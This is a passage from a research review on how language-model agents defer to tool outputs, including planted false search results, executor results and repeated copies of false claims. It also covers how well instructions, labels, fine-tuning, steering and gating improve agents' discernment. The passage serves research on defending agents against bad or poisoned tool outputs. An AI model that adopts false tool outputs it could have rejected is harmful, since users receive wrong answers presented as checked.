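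Models can also defer to a tool when its results don't arrive through a special channel. Wang and Vemuri's program sent the network's predictions to the agent as ordinary user messages, and the larger agents still copied nearly all of them. The agents' instructions had described the source as a tool, which may have been enough to make them defer.

Neither presentation experiment was designed to measure how the effect changes with size. The closest thing to a comparison is between GPT-5.4 nano and mini in Yang and colleagues' arithmetic test. Mini, the more capable model, still adopted nearly half of the false results from the executor. It adopted none of the false results from the user, while nano adopted 1.0% of those.

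The effect of format also weakens the best evidence that discernment grows with size, which Sun and colleagues found in Llama 3 models that read retrieved text. Varlamov and colleagues warn that tests using text may understate deference to executed tools, so discernment may improve less with size when the same models call tools.

### When the agent lacks the information

An agent may be unable to tell a good output from a bad one because nothing it can observe distinguishes them. Suppose that the outputs look alike and that the agent is equally confident in its own answer whether the tool is right or wrong. Any rule it uses will then make it follow right and wrong outputs equally often, so

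*H* = *F*, and *D* = 0.

This holds for a model of any size, but a larger model often has more information because it has memorised more facts and calculates more reliably. If this explanation is right, discernment should improve with size for stable facts and sums, but not for a bank balance or a price that changed this morning. Yang and colleagues' results on search fit this prediction, since the larger model's advantage was much smaller for fast-changing facts. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model's performance also fits, since it was better at telling right outputs from wrong ones only when it knew the answer. In Wang and Vemuri's experiment, even the best filter based on the available signals would have recovered only a small part of the loss. When Chu and Huang told models how a partner behaved and what each action would cost, GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly perfect choices.

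But agents also fail when they have the information they need. In Yang and colleagues' study, reasoning models often wrote down the correct result of a calculation but submitted the executor's false one. In Shah and Ozgur's fictional webs, GPT-5 usually failed to find the right answer when faced with the false article, while people using the same search tool nearly always found it.

Varlamov and colleagues converted each model's internal activity just before it replied into a ranking of possible next words, then checked where the model's own answer ranked. When Llama 3.1 8B was about to repeat a wrong tool output, its own correct answer typically still ranked first, while answers to unrelated questions had a median rank of 421. The correct answer typically ranked second in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen2.5 7B, it ranked around 26,000th, not much better than an unrelated answer.

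In some of these cases, the correct answer also appeared elsewhere in the prompt, which could have raised its rank. Excluding those cases left fewer examples but gave much the same results. So in two of the three families, the tool output did not remove the model's own answer. This does not show that the model could identify the right answer, because a model can retain an answer without any signal of whether to prefer it.

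### Will discernment arrive with scale?

Scale could improve judgement only under the explanations based on skill and information. If small models lack skill, they will first become more deferential as they grow. Better judgement can show only once all the models use tools reliably, and it may not show even then. If agents lack information, larger models will become discerning about more kinds of question as they learn enough to check the answers. They will never become discerning about facts available only through the tool, unless someone gives them another source.

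The other three explanations give less reason to expect discernment from scale alone. If larger models follow their context more readily, their judgement will improve only where their knowledge grows faster than that tendency. If the cause is training on reliable tools or the authority of the tool format, a larger model trained in the same way will keep the habit of deferring. Developers could break that habit by changing the training, but they often introduce new training methods and larger models together, so observers might credit the improvement to size.

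Researchers could separate the explanations by testing models of many sizes from one family, giving each model both correct and incorrect tool outputs, and measuring *H* and *F* while changing one condition at a time.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Make the tool call for the model and accept an answer in any format | Deference no longer rises with size among small models |
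| Context-following | Use only questions that no model in the family can answer alone | Larger models accept more outputs, right and wrong alike |
| Training | Fine-tune each size on the same number of runs, with tools that are always right or right 80% of the time | *F* is lower after training with faulty tools, and size matters much less |
| Tool format | Give the same text and instructions, but attribute the text to a tool, a user or a document | *F* depends on the stated source at every size |
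| Information | Add a second source or the tool's past error rate | *D* rises, especially in larger models |

The effects of training and tool format would be the hardest to separate, since a model presumably learns during training how much authority a tool has. Comparisons with base models could help, because if a format gets its authority from tool training, it should have little effect on a model without that training. Varlamov and colleagues' results give a first hint of this, since changing the tool output to a snippet affected the tuned Llama 3.1 8B but not its base version. But the change did not affect the tuned Gemma and Mistral models either, so tuning does not always create the effect.

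## Can discernment be trained or designed in?

Developers can try to improve an agent's discernment by changing its instructions, labelling its tools' outputs, retraining the model, altering the model's internal activity or having a separate program control its tool calls. Any of these methods can reduce how often the agent follows wrong outputs (*F*) simply by making it distrust all outputs. A method improves discernment only if the agent also keeps following right outputs when its own answer is wrong (*H*).

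### Instructions to check the tool

Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models: weigh the tool output against what the model already knew (*Compare*), seek independent counterevidence if the output conflicted with that knowledge (*Verify*), or report conflicting claims to the user (*Disclose*). Each cell shows the percentage of wrong outputs the model adopted, then its accuracy when the outputs were right.

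| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 / 94.2 | 39.0 / 68.1 | 40.2 / 99.8 |
| Compare | 67.6 / 90.9 | 29.3 / 63.7 | 31.2 / 100.0 |
| Verify | 70.0 / 94.2 | 35.2 / 69.9 | 30.4 / 99.9 |
| Disclose | 72.0 / 93.3 | 38.0 / 66.4 | 38.6 / 99.9 |

Verify comes closest to passing the test, because adoption fell with all three tools while accuracy did not fall when the outputs were correct. The arithmetic result is the most convincing because the six models solve only about 86% of the problems alone, so they must still have been accepting correct results that they could not have produced themselves.

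The average combines very different results from individual models. With Verify, search adoption fell clearly only in GPT-OSS-20B and Muse Glimmer, and sub-agent adoption rose in three of the six models. Compare's reduction in search accuracy with right results came almost entirely from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five models changed by less than a point. Qwen also received the false answer on only 204 of the 418 questions, compared with about 378 per run without the instruction, probably because it answered many questions from memory instead of searching.

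Some of the gains are also smaller when measured on the same questions. GPT-5.4 mini's search adoption fell from 72.0% to 56.1% with the Compare instruction, but by only 3.1 points on questions where it saw the false answer both with and without the instruction. The instruction made the model search on more questions, and it rarely adopted the false answer on the additional ones.

Verify may work better in practice than in this experiment, where the tools stayed wrong and the agent could not get the independent evidence it was told to seek. Forced reflection helped Claude models recover in the earlier mathematics test, but the tool there was wrong only once. But rejecting an output helps only if the agent has something better to use, so the fallback that Zhang and colleagues measured matters.

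Varlamov and colleagues gave four smaller models a more explicit instruction, telling them to trust their own knowledge when they were confident and the tool contradicted it, and otherwise to follow the tool. The table shows percentages without and with this instruction, for one wording of the rest of the prompt.

| Model | Keeps its right answer against a wrong tool | Follows a right tool | Abstains after a tool error |
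|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 9.3 → 50.6 | 87.8 → 79.4 | 89.3 → 29.7 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 4.8 → 25.0 | 80.2 → 82.6 | 100.0 → 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 11.9 → 37.3 | 82.6 → 75.1 | 88.8 → 22.5 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 10.2 → 18.9 | 88.2 → 85.8 | 75.6 → 58.5 |

Approximate *D* rose in all four models, by 0.33 in Llama and 0.06 in Mistral. Llama and Qwen paid for this by following fewer right outputs. Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of conflict occurs. With *a* and *t* again standing for the accuracy of the model alone and of the tool, suppose that retention rises by *r* and the following of right outputs falls by *h*. By the accuracy formula from the first section, the agent then gains only if

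*a*(1 − *t*)*r* > (1 − *a*)*th*.

Llama knew about 30% of the answers. With *r* = 0.41 and *h* = 0.08, the instruction helps it only if the tool is wrong at least about a third of the time. A model that knew 70% of the answers and had the same *r* and *h* would benefit once the tool was wrong 8% of the time.

A simple warning that tool outputs may be wrong also lowered Llama's abstention after tool errors from 89% to 16%. Since the model knew fewer than a third of the answers, many of its new replies were probably wrong guesses. A third instruction, which let the model decline if it could not tell which side was right, kept Llama's abstention high, but the model then followed correct outputs only 24% of the time, down from 88%. Gains in retention were also inconsistent, as only three of the 12 combinations of model and instruction raised it with all three prompt wordings.

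### Reliability labels

A tool provider could attach a reliability rating to each result. Yang and colleagues added such labels to their false search results and told the agents to consider them. Adoption was 70.3% with the label "low" and 74.9% with "high", compared with 75.4% without labels. Numerical scores made even less difference: adoption was 71.5% at a reliability of 0.10 and 73.7% at 0.95. When the prompt did not tell agents to consider the labels, no label had a statistically significant effect.

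These six models could answer about half the questions unaided, and on those a score of 0.10 should have been a strong reason to ignore the result. An agent with no answer of its own may reasonably report a result labelled 0.10, though it should at least warn the user. The named source also made little difference. Agents adopted 72.2% of false results attributed to Reuters and 71.1% of those attributed to X.

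Part of the effect probably came from the instruction to consider the labels. GPT-OSS-20B adopted false results less often even when they were labelled "high" (74.6%) than when they had no label (81.4%). The researchers labelled only false results, so the experiment cannot show whether a "low" label would also make agents reject correct results.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) also found little relation between a source's reliability and its influence on a model's answers. It measured how far GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini changed their answers after reading a claim, and compared that change with the reliability of the named source. The correlations were between 0.00 and 0.04, even when the prompt presented the claim as a search result.

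### Training on good and bad outputs

Researchers have tried three common training methods. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) teaches a model to imitate example answers. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) has the model attempt each question several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average.

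Yang and colleagues applied all three methods to search agents. Their SFT examples included 64 runs in which a model resisted a false result, along with the 194 runs with correct results described in the previous section. In each DPO pair, the preferred answer resisted a false result and the other adopted it. GRPO rewarded correct answers, whether or not the search results were correct. Each cell again shows adoption, then accuracy with correct results.

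| Training | Qwen3, 30 billion | GPT-OSS, 20 billion | Gemma 4, 31 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 / 92.8 | 68.8 / 94.5 | 67.2 / 95.5 |
| SFT | 78.6 / 90.7 | 78.6 / 85.6 | 71.6 / 91.9 |
| DPO | 78.4 / 91.1 | 67.4 / 93.8 | 66.1 / 95.2 |
| GRPO | 80.6 / 92.1 | 71.3 / 94.7 | 68.1 / 95.5 |

DPO lowered adoption in all three models, but by at most 4.7 points, and only Qwen's drop is clearly distinguishable from chance. GRPO raised adoption slightly in two of the three, though none of its effects is distinguishable from zero. SFT made two models worse on both measures. The training runs were small, with 327 pairs for DPO and 452 questions for GRPO, so they are weak evidence of what a developer could achieve with far more data.

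Yang and colleagues also tried *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model practises on its own answers while a teacher model scores them. This reduced Gemma 4 12B's use of search results without improving its judgement of them. The model received the false answer on only 91 to 180 of the 418 questions, down from 359, so it gave the false answer on roughly 18% to 35% of all questions instead of 68%. But when it did receive the false answer, it adopted it slightly more often than before, and its accuracy with right results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%.

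Varlamov and colleagues had more success with a simpler task, in which the model receives a single tool output and must answer immediately. Each question appeared twice in their training data, once with a correct output, which the model should follow, and once with a wrong one, which it should override. The table shows the change in percentage points on questions held out from training.

| Model | SFT: retention | SFT: follows a right tool | DPO: retention | DPO: follows a right tool |
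|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | +14.3 | no clear change | +5.8 | no clear change |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | +17.0 | +5.6 | +9.3 | no clear change |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | no gain | +5.9 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Mistral, 7 billion | +41.8 | −27.6 | +6.0 | −4.5 |

Both methods passed the researchers' test on Llama and Gemma and failed it on Qwen and Mistral, so the outcome depended more on the model than on the method.

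Mistral's results after SFT show how easily distrust of tools can be mistaken for discernment. It kept 53% of its right answers when the tool was wrong, far more than any other model did after fine-tuning, but it also followed right outputs much less often than before. Suppose Mistral knows 30% of the answers and consults a tool that is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. Mistral would be right and the tool wrong in about 30 cases, and training would save 13 of those answers. Mistral would be wrong and the tool right in about 630 cases, and training would make it lose 174 right answers. By the inequality above, the tool would have to be wrong about 60% of the time before training improved Mistral's overall accuracy.

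The result looks better when measured by *D*, which rose by about 0.14 for Mistral. The model did become somewhat more selective, but *D* weights both kinds of mistake equally, even though a model using a mostly reliable tool has many more chances to reject a right output than to accept a wrong one.

Gemma's improvement after SFT is more convincing because the model kept more right answers and accepted more right corrections. However, when its own answer and the tool's were both wrong, it repeated the tool's somewhat more often. It had apparently learned to rely on its memory for questions it could answer alone and on the tool for the rest, without getting better at detecting errors in unfamiliar material. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had shown the same pattern without this training.

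Some of what the models learned carried over to new material. On separate science questions, DPO raised the share of right answers Gemma kept from 66.9% to 78.1% when the false answer appeared as a bare tool value, and from 31.4% to 36.1% when it appeared in a passage. The same training lowered Gemma's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 28.2% to 20.6%. Only Gemma trained with SFT passed the main test with every prompt wording, and Llama trained with SFT still gave up about two-thirds of its right answers.

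### Training the agent to keep searching

Teaching an agent to find a better output may be more useful than teaching it how to treat the one it has. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) studied search agents that encounter several reworded copies of one false claim while the original source remains available. With eight copies, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 abandoned 61% of the answers it had got right with ordinary search results, and the 32-billion-parameter version abandoned 63%.

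The copies misled agents mainly by keeping them from retrieving the source. Three 7-billion-parameter agents adopted the false claim in 25% to 34% of cases when they had retrieved the source, and in 70% to 85% when they had not. Standard reinforcement learning made the problem worse. It rewards a right answer but scores a wrong answer the same as an abstention, so an agent does no worse by repeating the first claim it finds than by abstaining. The GRPO reward in the earlier search experiment had the same weakness.

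Yang, Zeng and Li first trained models on example searches that continued past the copies to the source. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer backed by the source, 0 for abstaining when an answer was available, and −λ for a wrong answer. If an agent that has found the source is right with probability *p*, answering has an expected reward of *p* − (1 − *p*)λ, so it should answer only if

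*p* > λ/(1 + λ).

The agent should always guess when λ is 0, but when λ is 1 it should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. The training data also included copies of true claims in the same wording, so the model could not succeed by distrusting repetition.

When faced with eight copies, three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters abandoned 61% to 70% of their right answers before training and 29% to 31% after. Training made these small models much more resistant than an untrained 32-billion-parameter model. But the trained agents reached the source in only 26% to 27% of cases, so much of the improvement probably came from abstaining. Precision on ordinary questions rose to between 47% and 55%, which is weaker evidence than a rise in *H*, because an agent can raise its precision by declining questions it finds hard.

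### Changing the model's activations

*Steering* changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. Researchers find a direction in the model's activations that is associated with a behaviour or condition, then add a multiple of it to the activations while the model generates text. Yang and colleagues used the average difference between activations after wrong and right code results as their direction. They hoped that pushing the model in the "wrong result" direction would make it less likely to accept code results. Each cell shows adoption of wrong results, accuracy with wrong results and accuracy with right results, in percent.

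| Strength | Qwen3, 30 billion | Gemma 4, 31 billion | GPT-OSS, 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 / 23 / 100 | 28 / 17 / 100 | 46 / 28 / 100 |
| 0.25 | 45 / 29 / 100 | 25 / 7 / 99 | 42 / 29 / 99 |
| 0.5 | 40 / 18 / 99 | 29 / 7 / 95 | 39 / 28 / 96 |
| 1 | 3 / 2 / 10 | 23 / 10 / 24 | 31 / 27 / 87 |

Only Qwen at a steering strength of 0.25 improved in the intended way. At full strength, it almost never adopted a wrong result, but it also got 90% of the problems wrong when the executor was right. GPT-OSS's adoption of wrong results fell from 46% to 31%, mainly because the share of problems on which it failed to finish an answer rose from 23% to 41%. Steering Gemma at half strength in the opposite direction raised its accuracy from 17% to 36% when the executor was wrong, so the direction does not work as a simple control for doubt.

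Varlamov and colleagues found a similar limit in an earlier version of their benchmark. They edited features that distinguished runs in which a model kept its own answer from runs in which it followed the tool. Strong edits reduced the rate at which the model followed the tool by 30 to 35 points, but increased the rate at which it returned to its own answer by at most 5 points. When they edited the activations at the tool output itself, Gemma sometimes gave its own answer and claimed the tool had stated it. The researchers suggest that an edit can suppress copying but cannot supply the answer the model has to produce instead.

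### Deciding outside the model

A separate program can keep some outputs from reaching the agent. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ToolGate* on agents that answer questions about images by using tools to do things like read text and detect objects. They asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL agent for its best answer before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The tool's output turned a wrong answer into a right one in 11.8% of calls and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.9%. The other calls didn't change whether the answer was right.

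ToolGate is a small classifier that reads the agent's text so far and its proposed tool call, then allows or blocks the call. With a classifier trained on other data sets, calls per question fell from 2.73 to 1.00, and the agent's token use fell to 64% of its former level. Average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 70.8% before. Asking the agent itself to judge whether each call was worthwhile doubled its calls and lowered accuracy to 60.0%.

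ToolGate saves money, but it adds little judgement about individual outputs. A version whose only input was the agent's choice of tool achieved most of the full version's accuracy gain when both were trained on the kinds of question used in the test. Like the gates for the graph tool, ToolGate is limited by its inputs, which don't include the image or the pending output.

If the gate allows a call, the agent still has to decide whether to believe the result. When Liu and colleagues falsely told an agent that a detector had not found an object visible in the image, the agent's probability that the object was present fell to 0.14. A sceptical prompt raised this to 0.46. With the same prompt, the probability stayed at 0.99 when the detector confirmed the object, but that does not show that a sceptical agent would still accept a correction when the tool is right.

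### Do these methods work better on larger models?

In the only comparison of prompts within a model family, the more capable model did not consistently benefit more. Yang and colleagues found that, in arithmetic, the Compare instruction lowered adoption from 48.8% to 23.7% in GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 60.4% to 53.3% in the less capable nano. The Verify instruction lowered adoption more in nano, from 60.4% to 31.3%, than in mini, from 48.8% to 41.3%. Neither instruction had a clear effect on either model in search.

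ToolGate did not work better with a larger model. When Liu and colleagues trained the gate on the same kinds of questions as the test, it raised the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 1.65 points and lowered the 235-billion-parameter model's by 1.32. They suggest that decisive calls were rarer in the stronger model and harder to predict from text, so the gate blocked too many of them.

The evidence on training covers only small models. Yang, Zeng and Li trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and both reached about the same level of resistance, but they did not train the 32-billion-parameter model they tested. Varlamov and colleagues did not train their 70-billion-parameter Llama either. The three main training methods in the search experiment and the steering experiments each used models from different families rather than several sizes from one family.

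It is therefore untested whether training or steering improves discernment more in large models than in small ones. Larger models could benefit more because they know more answers and so have more to gain from keeping them, as the break-even points for the source instruction illustrate.
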